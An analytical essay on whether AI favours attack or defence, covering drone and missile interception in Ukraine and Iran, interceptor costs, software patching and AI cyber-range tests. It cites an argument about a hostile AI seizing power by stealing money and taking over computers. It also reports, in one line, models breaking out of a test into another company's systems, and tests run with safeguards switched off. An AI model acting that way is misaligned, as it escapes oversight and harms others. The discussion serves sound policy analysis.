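Inspectors would have to monitor factories as well as count weapons, because the flexible factories that Drexler expects would make breakout easier. Breakout is a switch from a permitted force to a forbidden one, faster than others can respond. A plant that could make 1,000 drones a day would produce the 9,000 in nine days, so inspectors would have to watch factories and their supplies closely enough to raise the alarm within days. The defender would also need either spare interceptors or factories that could respond as fast.

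The surplus also has to be recognisably defensive, or a neighbour would count the 4,000 interceptors as a growing offensive force and arm in response. For expensive interceptors, then, the claim that defence can outmatch offence depends on observers being able to recognise defences and check compliance.

### Can well-positioned AI thwart anything?

Drexler's truism that advanced AI resources can thwart anything if governments position them properly avoids the question of cost, because it lets the defender act at whatever point is easiest. Stopping a missile at the factory is easier than stopping it in flight. Someone with enough foresight and access could have prevented almost any particular attack.

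A government needs more than defences that work when properly positioned. It does not know which attack is coming, so it needs one affordable set of defences that works against all the likely ones. In the mountain example, 5,000 troops in the right pass can stop 10,000 attackers, but a defender who cannot tell which pass is the right one needs 50,000. Assuming proper positioning can therefore understate the cost of defence by a factor of ten. The same kind of claim can also be made for offence, since a well-placed AI system could get past all but a few defences.

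The truism comes closer to being useful where the possible routes are few and known. A country can guard ten passes, and a treaty can limit the number of missiles. It is less useful where an attacker can invent a new route, which AI may make easier. AI may also help defenders look for such routes, but the attacker has to find only one that they missed.

The easiest place to stop a weapon is often inside the country making it, but a defender can act there only with the rival's consent or by committing an act of war. Short of war, the easiest defence therefore depends on the agreement that the defences are supposed to make possible.

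### Why attackers may keep the advantage

The mountain passes take many troops to hold because the attacker chooses where to strike. AI-directed sensors and mutual inspection could reduce this advantage by showing where an attacker was massing its forces. In the invasion model, a defender with good warning would not need to spread its troops evenly. But attackers would also use AI to deceive defenders, hiding their preparations and staging false ones, much as the Allies did before the Normandy landings.

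The arguments that AI will favour attackers are mostly general. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, regard the technology as broadly neutral but argue that offensive uses are often easier to build and deploy, because exploiting an existing weakness takes less planning and coordination than protecting everything. They note that almost anyone can make a deepfake, whereas countering one may require many organisations to work together. The paper covers AI's effect on society as a whole and presents no measurements. A government defending its territory has a single chain of command, which removes some of the coordination problem.

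Layers of defence help only if the attacker has to pass through all of them. Three layers that each stop 90 per cent of attacks let through one attack in a thousand. Separate domains, such as computer networks, food supply and airspace, give the attacker a choice of targets. If each of five domains has a 99 per cent chance of holding, an attacker who tries them all has about a 5 per cent chance of success. If one of them has only a 50 per cent chance, the attacker can ignore the other four. Extra spending on the strongest defences then buys very little.

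Otto Barten and Sammy Martin (2025) argue in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, a post written partly with AI, that defence faces a "many-to-one" problem. A hostile AI system can defeat the whole framework by winning in any one domain where victory is sufficient. Their examples concern an AI system trying to seize power, so they apply imperfectly to rival states. A state that disabled its rival's power grid would still face the rival's army and perhaps its nuclear weapons. The argument is strongest where a single success would be decisive, as with an engineered pandemic or the loss of the systems that command the other defences.

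They also argue that defenders have to obey laws that attackers can ignore. An AI system working for the police can act only after somebody breaks a law, and only within the country, while one working for an army risks starting a war if it acts abroad. A hostile system could steal money, take over computers and pay people to help it. They acknowledge that the defender may have more money and staff, and can count on the authorities to cooperate. The legal constraint matters most when the defence depends on acting before anyone has done anything illegal.

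Making both sides faster does not necessarily favour either. If AI made missiles, sensors and interceptors all ten times faster, their relative speeds would stay the same. The balance shifts towards the attacker when part of the defence cannot speed up. Suppose an attack takes 30 minutes to arrive, the machines need 10 minutes to detect it and respond, and an officer needs 5 minutes to approve the response. The defence has 15 minutes to spare. If every machine becomes ten times faster, the attack arrives in 3 minutes, but the defence needs 6 because the officer still takes 5. A government could let the machines fire without approval, but then nobody could stop them if they acted on a false alarm.

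Drexler expects AI to speed up adaptation as well, so that defenders could quickly correct whatever weaknesses an attack exposed. Armies have often done this. Trager and his co-authors describe how the Soviet Union lost some four million soldiers in the second half of 1941 and by 1943 had built defences deep enough to stop a major German offensive at Kursk. The distance to Moscow gave it time to learn. France had no such distance in 1940 and lost before its army could change its methods. Faster adaptation would help a country only if its first defences held long enough for it to adapt.

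## Drones and counter-drone defence in Ukraine and the Middle East

The wars in Ukraine and the Middle East provide real prices and interception rates for the kind of contest Drexler expects, in which both sides mass-produce weapons that partly fly themselves. Most of these figures come from governments at war, which have reasons to make their own defences look good, and outsiders can check few of them.

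The main long-range drone in both wars is the Shahed, an Iranian design with a propeller engine that flies to a programmed location and explodes there. Russia builds its own versions under the name Geran. In mid-2026 it began launching large numbers of much faster versions with jet engines.

### The layers of defence

A defender first has to detect the drone. Shaheds can fly low, where radar loses small objects among the echoes from hills and buildings, so Ukraine also uses a network of microphones to pick up their engine noise. Russia tries to overload these detection systems with foam and plywood decoys. The decoys make up about a third of its mass attacks, according to Military Times' *Novel interceptor drones bend air-defense economics in Ukraine's favor* (2026).

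Jamming costs almost nothing per drone because one transmitter can affect many at once. Transmitters drown out the satellite signals that a Shahed navigates by, or send false ones, so the drone drifts off course. Against smaller drones, jammers break the radio link to the pilot. Jamming does not affect a drone that needs neither satellite signals nor a radio link.

Guns are the next cheapest option. Ukraine's mobile fire groups drive machine guns into the path of an attack, but the guns' range is so short that a country needs a great many crews. C-RAM, a radar-controlled rapid-fire gun used by American forces, protects single sites well. *Last Rounds?*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), notes that falling projectiles limit its use over populated areas.

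Interceptor drones are small aircraft that ram an attacking drone or explode beside it. Ukraine pays $3,000 to $5,000 for each. They must be fast enough to catch the attacker, and their range is short, so crews must wait near its route.

Missiles reach further and hit faster targets, but an AMRAAM, an air-defence missile fired from aircraft or the ground, costs about $1 million, and a Patriot interceptor costs more than $3 million. Ballistic missiles arrive at several times the speed of sound, and CSIS sees no good substitute against them for Patriot, THAAD (which intercepts at higher altitudes than Patriot) and the Standard Missiles carried by warships.

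A laser shot would cost only a few dollars, but the laser has to hold its beam on one spot for several seconds, so it handles one target at a time. Cloud or dust also weakens the beam. Israel's defence ministry said in 2025 that prototype lasers had shot down Hezbollah drones. The Ukrainian General Staff did not mention lasers when it listed the forces that fought off Russian drones in one week of November 2026.

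### What software does and what people decide

AI has spread in these wars largely as a way to counter jamming. The pilot of a small attack drone watches its video and steers it by radio, and a jammer near the target cuts the link in the last few hundred metres. Both armies now use two methods to get around this.

Some drones trail a thin optical fibre that unwinds from a spool and carries the video and commands. Jammers cannot affect this link, and the drone sends out no radio signal for a defender to detect. But the spool adds weight, the fibre can snag or break, and its length limits the drone's range.

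Other drones use terminal guidance to finish the flight without the pilot. The pilot marks a target on the screen, and onboard software tracks the target's image and steers towards it after the link fails. This needs only a cheap processor, and a person still chooses the target.

Software also marks likely vehicles and positions in reconnaissance video for analysts to confirm. In air defence, computers have long helped allocate interceptors. Israel's Iron Dome predicts where each rocket will land and does not intercept those heading for open ground. Patriot crews normally approve each shot but can let the system fire by itself, a mode that has contributed to friendly fire.

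People still choose which targets to attack and when to launch, and they do much of the steering of interceptor drones. Russia has fitted some Shaheds with rear-facing infrared spotlights to blind the pilots chasing them. SkyFall, the Ukrainian company that makes the P1-Sun interceptor, says pilots will be able to fly its interceptors from anywhere in the world, according to UNIAN's *Українські дрони P1-Sun перехопили понад 3000 "Шахедів" з початку 2026 року* (2026). This would take them out of danger, but they would still be needed. Manufacturers also advertise drones that pick their own targets, but observers can rarely confirm what the software did on a particular flight.

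### Ukraine's air war in 2026

Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi tracked launches and interceptions week by week for the Ukrainian outlet Texty in *A war of drones* (2026). They counted at least 57,549 long-range drones, including decoys, launched between January and October, or about 5,750 a month, according to *How the battle for Ukraine’s skies changed in 2026*, a summary on the Ukrainian site Censor.net. The highest monthly figure was 8,100, in May.

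The share that Ukraine stopped has moved up and down. The figures below come from Ukrainian officials or from Ukrainian press reports.

| Period | Conventional drones | Jet-powered drones | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | – | – | 80% |
| March 2026 | – | – | 90% |
| Late September 2026 | – | 55% | – |
| October 2026 | 89% | 66% | 75% |
| 22–28 November 2026 | 91% | 77% | 83% |

Ukraine's interception rate rose over the winter while Russia was launching air attacks in record numbers. Kossov (2026), in *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine’s interception rate climbs to 90%*, reports that the defence ministry credited new systems and better versions of proven ones. Interceptor drones were the fastest-growing part of the defence. Ukraine made 100,000 of them in 2025, and front-line units received more than 1,500 a day in December and January, up from about 1,000. By February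 they accounted for more than 70 per cent of the Shaheds shot down over Kyiv.

Russia responded with jet-powered drones, launching about 350 in June and 1,500 in July, and the share that Ukraine stopped began to fall. Harasym and colleagues blame Ukrainian leaders for failing to anticipate this. In September, Ukraine shot down 55 per cent of jet-powered drones (Zoria, 2026, *Ukraine’s jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%*). In October, it shot down 4,859 of 6,473 drones of all types, according to General Staff figures in UA.News' *Defense forces shot down more than 4,800 Russian drones in October 2026* (2026), so about 1,600 got past the defences. The General Staff's interception rates imply that about 60 per cent of the October total were jet-powered.

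Ukraine's interception rate then partly recovered. In the last full week of November, it stopped 871 of 1,126 jet-powered drones (77%), according to General Staff figures in UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones*. The rate against jet-powered drones rose by more than 20 percentage points in about two months, although the overall figures for October and November are not quite comparable because the November count includes decoys.

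Defenders can therefore adapt quickly, as Drexler expects, but so can attackers, and Ukraine suffered several months of heavier damage in the meantime. Russia may also launch more drones. Zelenskyy says captured documents show Moscow planning to spend $12 billion on jet drones and similar weapons in 2027. The aviation expert Bohdan Dolintse said that Russia aimed to make at least 3,000 jet-powered drones a month by the end of 2026, in UNN's *Ukraine intercepts up to 99% of Russian attack drones*. The General Staff's October figures imply that Russia launched about 3,900 of them that month, so it may already have passed that target or been drawing on a stockpile. Dolintse also claimed that Ukraine stops 95 to 99 per cent of conventional drones, well above the General Staff's figure.

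### What it costs to stop a drone

CSIS estimates that a Shahed costs Russia as little as $35,000. A Patriot interceptor costs about 85 times as much, so a country that relied on Patriots against drones would soon run out of money or interceptors.

Zelenskyy claims that interceptor drones have an average success rate of more than 60 per cent. At that rate, each kill takes fewer than two interceptors and costs at most about $8,000, a quarter of the price of a Shahed. But according to the army, interceptor drones flew about 6,300 sorties in February and destroyed just over 1,500 Russian drones, or about one for every four sorties. If every sortie used up an interceptor, each kill cost between $13,000 and $21,000. The true cost is probably lower, because an interceptor that finds no target can sometimes return.

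The cost-exchange ratio for a conventional Shahed is therefore below one on either estimate. The calculation leaves out the cost of radars and crews, and it treats every target as a $35,000 Shahed, though many are cheaper decoys or small reconnaissance drones.

Mukhina (2026), in *Ukraine's top war charity names only way to save $25,000*, reports that stopping a jet-powered drone costs between $2,000 with an interceptor drone and $4 million with a missile. The charity, founded by the volunteer Serhii Sternenko, argues that only cheap interceptors keep the defence affordable. Ukraine has already developed interceptors for jet-powered drones, but as of October its manufacturers still had to refine and mass-produce them.

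Nobody outside the Ukrainian forces can say exactly how many drones the interceptors destroy. In *Ukraine doubles supplies of interceptor drones for air defense* (2026), a Censor.net report, the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, claimed that they destroyed more than 33,000 in March, whereas Texty's figure for May is 3,500. Fedorov's figure probably includes the small drones used near the front. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine’s Defence Forces have neutralized over 400,000 russian drones* (2026) reports 408,000 hits by all weapons in just under ten months, of which only about 35,000 were on Shahed types.

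Ukraine also attacks Russia with large numbers of drones. Russia's defence ministry claims to have shot down more than 122,000 in the first eleven months of 2026, according to Kommersant's *В ноябре над Россией сбили 15,8 тыс. дронов* (2026). The claimed daily average rose from 118 at the start of the year to 537 by November. The ministry doesn't say how many drones Ukraine launched, so an interception rate can't be calculated from its figures.

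### The front line and the bomber bases

Near the front in Ukraine, small drones have made it dangerous for either army to move. Reconnaissance drones watch the roads, and first-person-view drones, which pilots steer using video from a camera on the nose, can strike up to about 20 miles away. Tanks and trucks that gather for an assault draw fire long before they reach the enemy's trenches. Both armies have largely stopped massing armour and send infantry forward in groups of two or three. Russia kept gaining ground in 2025, but slowly and with heavy losses.

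Shooting down the small drones has not reopened the roads, because Russia has replaced them quickly enough to keep the front under watch. Ukraine's ministry counted hits on about 373,000 fixed-wing and multirotor drones between January and late October 2026, more than 1,200 a day. Ukrainian forces stopped more than 43,000 tactical drones in October, according to the air force tally in UNN's *Ukraine's Defense Forces destroyed more than 8,000 aerial targets in October* (2026).

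The same type of drone can also attack far from the front. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service struck several Russian air bases with small quadcopters that it had smuggled into Russia on lorries, hidden in the roofs of wooden cabins. One of the bases was in Siberia, more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. Pilots flew the drones over Russian mobile phone networks, and the service said that software took over if the signal failed. The service claimed to have hit 41 aircraft with 117 drones. American officials estimated that the drones hit about 20 aircraft and destroyed about 10 of those.

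Some of those aircraft were bombers that can carry nuclear weapons, so drones costing perhaps a few thousand dollars each had damaged part of Russia's deterrent. The attack also weakens one of the simplest tests for a defensive weapon, which is short range. Gholz and colleagues could call coastal missiles defensive because they cannot reach far, but a lorry can carry short-range quadcopters close to distant targets.

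### Iran's attacks on Israel and the Red Sea campaign

Iran's first direct attack on Israel, in April 2024, involved about 120 ballistic missiles, 30 cruise missiles and 170 drones. About nine ballistic missiles hit, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI, 2025). Israel claimed to have stopped 99 per cent of the attack, but only about 92 per cent of the ballistic missiles failed to hit, including some that broke down. The drones took hours to arrive, which gave Israel and its partners time to prepare. Iran relied on ballistic missiles when it attacked again that October, and FPRI considered that Iran's most successful strike up to then.

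During the same period the Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement in Yemen, fired missiles and drones at ships in the Red Sea. American warships used about 200 Standard Missiles over roughly a year, according to CSIS's *The Depleting Missile Defense Interceptor Inventory*. The warships protected themselves well, but many shipping companies sent their vessels round Africa. Even when a defence stops most attacks, the people it protects may be unwilling to accept the remaining risk.

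In June 2025 Israel and Iran fought for 12 days. The Israeli military counted about 550 Iranian ballistic missiles and about 1,000 drones, according to The Times of Israel. Israel's defence ministry claimed that the country intercepted 86 per cent of the missiles and 99 per cent of the drones, and that this prevented $15 billion in losses, Janes reported.

JINSA, a Washington institute that favours close ties with Israel, counted 574 Iranian missiles and about 57 hits on populated areas. JINSA's *Missile and Interceptor Cost Estimates During the U.S.-Israel-Iran War* (2025) puts the price of the missiles at between $1.1 billion and $6.6 billion, or $18 million to $115 million for each hit. The defence was also expensive, with American forces firing more than 150 THAAD and about 80 ship-launched SM-3 interceptors in less than two weeks.

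Interceptors were only part of the reason so few missiles landed. Israeli aircraft also controlled the sky over Iran's missile bases, hit mobile launchers as they emerged and blocked the entrances to tunnels where others were stored. JINSA's *Shielded by Fire* (2025) also attributes much of this success to air-defence cooperation that the United States improvised among several countries.

### The war with Iran in 2026

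The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. According to CSIS, Iran launched over 500 ballistic missiles and 2,000 drones in the first four days. A week into the war, its drone launches had fallen by 83 per cent and its missile launches by 90 per cent. Jalal, in *DATA*, counted at least 7,911 projectiles by 7 April, 83 per cent of them aimed at Arab states.

The Gulf states and Israel claimed high interception rates:

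- By 3 March the United Arab Emirates had detected 186 ballistic missiles and intercepted 172. Thirteen fell into the sea and one landed on its territory, according to the official statistics that Reuters (2026) collected.
- By 8 March the UAE had detected 1,422 drones and intercepted 1,342, or 94 per cent, as Breaking Defense (2026) reported.
- By 22 March Israel said it had stopped about 92 per cent of more than 400 ballistic missiles, according to Arab News' *Iran has fired 400 missiles at Israel, 92 percent intercepted* (2026).

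CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* notes that the United States had not independently verified the Gulf figures, though they match Ukraine's best results. The UAE soon stopped publishing both numbers. Khaleej Times' *UAE intercepts 17 ballistic missiles, 35 drones after US-Iran ceasefire* (2026) gives a total of 537 ballistic missiles and 2,256 drones intercepted by 8 April. Subtracting that day's 17 missiles and 35 drones leaves 520 and 2,221, exactly the numbers Jalal lists as fired at the UAE by 7 April. Because the same numbers are counted as interceptions in one tally and launches in the other, neither tally can show how many got through.

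Iran launched about 650 ballistic missiles at Israel before the ceasefire of 8 April, killing 20 Israelis, and half of the missiles carried warheads that scatter small bombs over a wide area, according to The New Arab (2026). JINSA found that the defenders stopped 90 per cent of Iranian missiles and drones, but that Iran weakened the defences by hitting radars and communication links, according to Jewish Insider's *Why Israelis are still running for shelter* (2026).

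The United States mostly avoided firing Patriots at drones, but it had too few cheap interceptors. It and the Gulf states used helicopters, aircraft with guns, and air-to-air missiles, some of which cost $1 million each. Ukraine sent specialists to the region, and Zelenskyy said that Ukrainian interceptor drones had shot down Shaheds in several countries.

### Running out of interceptors

Defending against ballistic missiles used up interceptors much faster than factories could replace them. CSIS estimated that American forces fired 1,060 to 1,430 of their roughly 2,330 Patriot interceptors in the first 39 days of the Iran war, a figure cited by the International Institute for Strategic Studies and summarised in *Media Monitor* (2026). By late July, after the fighting had resumed, CSIS estimated that about 65 per cent of the stock was gone and fewer than 1,000 interceptors were left, according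 to Military Times' *Iran war depleted US Patriot missile stockpiles, creating readiness challenges, experts say* (2026).

CSIS bases these rough estimates on public budget documents. In the estimate the institute cited, the United States used 190 to 290 of about 360 THAAD interceptors before the ceasefire, which would leave at most 170. In July, CSIS estimated that 234 to 278 remained. The Pentagon has not confirmed any of these numbers and insists that it has everything it needs.

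Smaller stocks of interceptors can shrink even faster. The missile researcher Fabian Hoffmann estimated that the UAE might have used between 20 and 40 per cent of its ballistic missile interceptors in the first 48 hours, Hvylya reported. He assumed that the defenders fired an average of 2.5 interceptors at each of 165 missiles. With Patriots, that would cost more than $7.5 million for each incoming missile. JINSA prices the two missiles that Iran probably used most in 2025 at $250,000 and $5 million, so the defender would spend roughly 1.5 to 30 times as much as the attacker.

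CSIS's *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories* warned that the shortage might force commanders to take more risks with interceptions. Mark Cancian, who co-wrote it, told the Associated Press that the chance of a missile getting through "may not go up a lot, but it goes up a little" (*Recent fighting with Iran further draws down key US air defense stockpiles*, 2026). The *New York Times* reported on 25 July that President Trump had shelved plans to escalate the war partly because stocks were low, according to Small Wars Journal's *The Munitions Reckoning* (2026). By then the war had cost an estimated $37.5 billion, and the Pentagon was asking Congress for another $67 billion to restock and repair.

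Money can't quickly rebuild missile stocks. CSIS estimates that a new order now takes more than four years to deliver in full, and CSIS's *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory* projects that Patriot and THAAD stocks will need three years or more to recover. Lockheed Martin plans to raise Patriot output from 600 a year to 2,000 by 2030. Ukraine built 100,000 interceptor drones in a single year, though the type barely existed a few years earlier. If AI could shorten missile lead times, Drexler's implementation capacity would matter most for the complex missiles, which are the slowest to produce.

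American intelligence agencies estimated in November, with low confidence, that Iran still had between 1,500 and 2,500 missiles, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intel Says Iran Still Has 2,500 Missiles* (2026). At Hoffmann's figure of 2.5 interceptors per missile, stopping even 1,500 would take 3,750 interceptors, about three times as many Patriot and THAAD interceptors as CSIS thought the United States had in July. Allies have their own interceptors, however, and Iran may lack the launchers to fire all its missiles. Fighting around the Strait of Hormuz had picked up again by December. American forces were shooting down about a dozen Iranian drones a day, and Iran had struck at least 15 merchant ships since mid-November, according to The Times of Israel's *US-Iran fighting around Hormuz heating up significantly*.

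### Do drones favour attack or defence?

Some analysts conclude that drones have given attackers a lasting advantage. The Center for War/Peace Studies' *Offense Without Limits* (2025), for example, argues that a $20,000 drone can destroy a $2 million defence system, that countermeasures cost far more than the drones they stop, and that defence is becoming unaffordable. The cost argument holds fairly well for ballistic missiles and for countries that have only expensive interceptors, but Ukraine's prices contradict it for conventional Shaheds. The Center also gives no evidence for its claim that swarms benefit attackers exponentially but defenders only linearly.

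The Center also concedes that front lines in Ukraine have hardened, which supports the view that drones favour defence on the ground but not in the air. Attackers now take very heavy losses to gain territory, while neither side can stop the other from hitting cities, refineries and air bases. But Russia's tens of thousands of long-range drones have not made Ukraine give up, and CSIS judged that Iran's attacks did not reduce American and allied operations.

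In the best-documented recent week, about one Russian drone in six got through. A country can survive that rate only if the warheads are conventional, so Drexler's defensive stability requires a stronger defence.

The ground war also fails Jervis's second test, because the drones that defend the front line are attack drones. An army buying them to stop an invasion buys the same equipment as one planning to strike its neighbour's supply roads. In Jervis's scheme, this is the case where defence has the advantage but offensive and defensive forces look alike.

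The Middle Eastern interception rates may also overstate what a purely defensive arrangement could achieve, because Israel and the United States kept Iran's salvos small partly by bombing its launchers. Israel claimed to have disabled 70 per cent of them by the sixteenth day of the 2026 war. Two powers that had given up the means to attack each other could not bomb each other's launchers, so they would have to rely on interceptors alone or on a treaty that kept the number of launchers low.

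People still fly most of the drones, so none of these wars has tested far more capable AI. A human pilot can chase only one target at a time, so the number of trained crews limits how many drones Ukraine can engage at once. Software that could fly interceptors unaided would remove that limit and make the defences harder to overwhelm. But the attacker's drones could use similar software to coordinate their arrival, spot the interceptor crews and change course. The record so far doesn't show which side's improvement would matter more.

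We can learn equally little from the wars about whether a rival could accept interceptors as purely defensive. An interceptor drone carries a camera and often an explosive charge, and a pilot who can hit a moving Shahed could probably hit a parked aircraft. Ukraine records every hit on video in DELTA, its battlefield management system, and a government technology agency checks the footage. Commanders can use these records to see what each interceptor has done, but a neighbour would want to know what attacks the unused ones could carry out.

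## Cyber and biological defence

Cyber security and protection against disease are the areas where a state could most easily build defences without frightening a rival, because software patches and air filters are not weapons. Drexler relies on both kinds of defence. There is far more evidence from 2026 about AI and computer attacks than about AI and pandemics.

### The race to patch

A vulnerability is a mistake in software that lets someone do something its owner did not intend, such as reading private files. Attackers and defenders find vulnerabilities the same way, so a better tool for finding them helps both.

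After a software flaw is discovered, the defender has more work to do than the attacker. An attacker needs one method that works against one target, while a defender has to confirm that the flaw is real, write a patch, check that it breaks nothing else, and persuade everyone who runs the program to install it. Publishing the patch also shows attackers where the flaw was. Attackers typically need days or weeks to turn a patch into a working attack, and this time has been shrinking, according to *Tipping the Scales* (Withers, 2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

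If attackers need 10 days to exploit a software flaw and a company takes 14 to patch it, the company is exposed for 4 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to 1 day and the company's to 7, the company is exposed for 6 days, even though it patches twice as fast.

AI has greatly increased the number of flaws that defenders find. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *同比增 1860.32%：微软 11 月共修复 1235 个漏洞* (2026), relays a count of 1,235 flaws that Microsoft fixed in its November updates, up 1,860% from a year earlier.

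| Month | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| June | 66 | 206 |
| July | 130 | 622 |
| August | 111 | 421 |
| September | 86 | 974 |
| October | 172 | 1,411 |
| November | 63 | 1,235 |

Microsoft fixed more flaws in October 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Cybernews' *Microsoft fixes 1,400+ vulnerabilities in October, exceeding 2025's annual total*. The company credits AI, including its own system of several models that scan source code and pass likely flaws to engineers.

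These counts show how fast defenders are finding flaws, but not how many remain. Comparing independent searches would give a better idea of how many are left. If two tools each find 100 flaws in a program and 90 are the same, few probably remain. If only 5 are the same, the program probably has about 2,000 in total. Withers asks whether stronger models find everything that weaker ones do. If so, the country with the strongest model could share its tools at little risk, because rivals with weaker models would find few flaws it had missed.

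Attackers use only a small fraction of known flaws. According to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026), software makers and researchers had catalogued about 95,000 flaws by November, but the US government's list of flaws known to have been exploited had grown by only 217, or about one for every 440 catalogued. A security team that fixes those first therefore removes much of the danger. But the list includes only flaws that somebody noticed being exploited, and AI may make it easy to exploit flaws that attackers used to ignore.

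Installing the fixes is now the harder part. Security teams often test updates before deploying them, and the huge monthly batches put these teams under strain, as Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) describes. Their caution is reasonable because, according to Tom's Guide's *Microsoft just patched a record 1,400+ flaws*, Microsoft had to issue an emergency repair after its September updates caused problems. But when attackers were already using one of the flaws fixed in October, the US cyber agency gave federal agencies only three days to act.

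### What AI can do against a network

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI models attack computers, partly on simulated company networks called cyber ranges. In May 2026 it reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed a 32-step attack on one range in 6 of 10 attempts. In 3 of 10 attempts, it also solved a second range that no earlier model had solved. Both ranges were small and undefended, and the models started with access to them. AISI also estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could reliably complete had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, and the newest models were ahead of that trend.

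In December AISI published results from a harder range in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy imitates a company that does sensitive research, with separate networks for office staff, administrators and researchers. Its designers did not plant a way in. They spent five months building it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The run counts below come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, and the times and costs come from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

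| OpenAI model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI had switched off the safeguards that stop the public versions from helping with attacks. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. The network had automatic protective software, but no security staff or AI systems to respond to the intrusion. It also lacked the patches released from September onwards, so the test does not show whether the record updates would have stopped the models. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) cautioned that the test does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. It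 still urged organisations to fix flaws "within hours, not days".

A defender could pay the same $168 to attack its own network and find its weaknesses first. But Montenegro (2026) argues in *Why AI Learned to Attack Before It Learned to Defend* that it is clear when an attack has succeeded, while no equally cheap test can prove that a defence will hold. Developers train models partly by rewarding results that a computer can check, so he expects attacking skills to improve first. Better tests of defence would help, and AISI plans to add active defenders to its ranges.

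### Giving defenders a head start

In August 2026 more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, signed OpenAI's open letter *A call for collective action on cyber defense*. They warned of a "limited window" before AI-enabled attacks become far more common, and asked governments to pay for better security at hospitals and water utilities. The window may last only months, according to CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"*.

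The companies behind Akrites, a project to repair open-source software, report in *We All Depend on Open Source. We Will Defend It Together* that a machine can now find a serious flaw in a major open-source program in minutes, faster than the program's maintainers can write fixes. Finding one used to take an expert weeks.

Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic & 100+ Tech Firms Warn Of Narrowing Window* points out that the August letter contained no specific commitments, deadlines or money. Critics in Global Security Mag's *100+ companies call for collective AI cyber defense actions* add that many signatories sell the defences they want governments to fund. Some also build the models that are shortening the time defenders have, and OpenAI organised the letter weeks after its own models broke out of a test and into another company's systems. These conflicts of interest are good reasons to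 question the letter's proposed remedy, but AISI's results support its warning.

Developers can lengthen the window by giving defenders strong models first, so that they can search important programs for flaws before attackers have a comparable tool. In April 2026, OpenAI began offering security firms a specialised model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, along with $10 million in grants, according to its *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026). How long the head start lasts depends partly on open-weight models, which anybody can download and run without the developer's safeguards. In 2025 these were 6 to 10 months behind the best models on AISI's cyber tests. AISI has since found a smaller gap, though its comparison predates Mythos Preview.

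A five-month head start would help little if a water utility takes a year to replace its old control software. Phased release also does not hold back a state that trains its own models. Withers reports that dozens of Chinese government-backed projects are developing automated tools for finding and exploiting flaws. Between the United States and China, the length of the head start depends on which country has the better model.

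### Software with proofs

Drexler's long-run answer is provably secure software. A proof covers every possible input, whereas testing covers only the inputs somebody tries. But before anything can be proved, somebody has to write the specification, an exact statement of what the program must and must not do.

The best-known example is seL4, a small operating-system core that Australian researchers proved correct in 2009. It has about 8,700 lines of code, and the proof took about 20 person-years. Windows has roughly 50 million lines, so proving it correct at that rate would take more than 100,000 person-years. Drexler expects AI to do this work cheaply, and to write new software together with its proof. A computer can check each proof, so people could rely on proofs even from an unreliable AI system.

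A proof covers only the specification and the model of the computer that it assumes. Suppose a bank proves that nobody can withdraw more than an account's balance. A thief with a stolen password can still withdraw the whole balance, because the specification did not cover who was asking. A program can also be correct while the processor running it leaks secrets, as researchers showed for most modern processors in 2018. A proof also does not stop an employee from giving a password to a convincing caller. Withers reports that experts thought AI had, by 2025, helped attackers most with this kind of deception.

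Even with these gaps, governments that adopted proofs for their software could force attackers to steal credentials, bribe staff or tamper with equipment instead. These methods are slower and harder to repeat on thousands of targets.

### The years before that

In *The End-State Fallacy*, Dan Lahav, who heads the AI security company Irregular, accepts that AI may one day check every line of code and repair flaws before attackers can use them. But he calls it a mistake to assume that the transition will resemble this future. He argues that AI is currently increasing attackers' power faster than defenders', and he wants a deliberate effort to speed up defence. A state that expected formally verified software within ten years would still have to defend its existing power grid in the meantime.

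Withers argues that the transition might go badly because the most capable models are expensive to run and often find more vulnerabilities the longer they run. An attacker might spend $10,000 searching one system for a way in. A government with 5,000 systems would have to spend $50 million to search each one as thoroughly. This argument is weaker for widely used programs, because Microsoft can search Windows once and use the results to protect every customer. It applies more to software that only one organisation uses, and to the way each organisation connects its machines.

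Defenders also suffer more from unreliable AI. An attacker whose tool fails nine times out of ten can keep trying, but a hospital cannot install a patch that has a one-in-ten chance of shutting down its systems. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers worldwide. Faster attacks push defenders to patch automatically, which makes accidents like this more likely.

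Withers is more balanced than this list suggests. He thinks AI currently tends to help defenders on the margin, because it can watch large networks and respond at machine speed. He gives the dangers more space because they would be more serious, without claiming that the evidence for them is stronger. In September 2025 he also called a fully autonomous hacker speculative. AISI's December result makes one seem less speculative, though the test network had no active defenders. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) gathers arguments on both sides without trying to settle the question.

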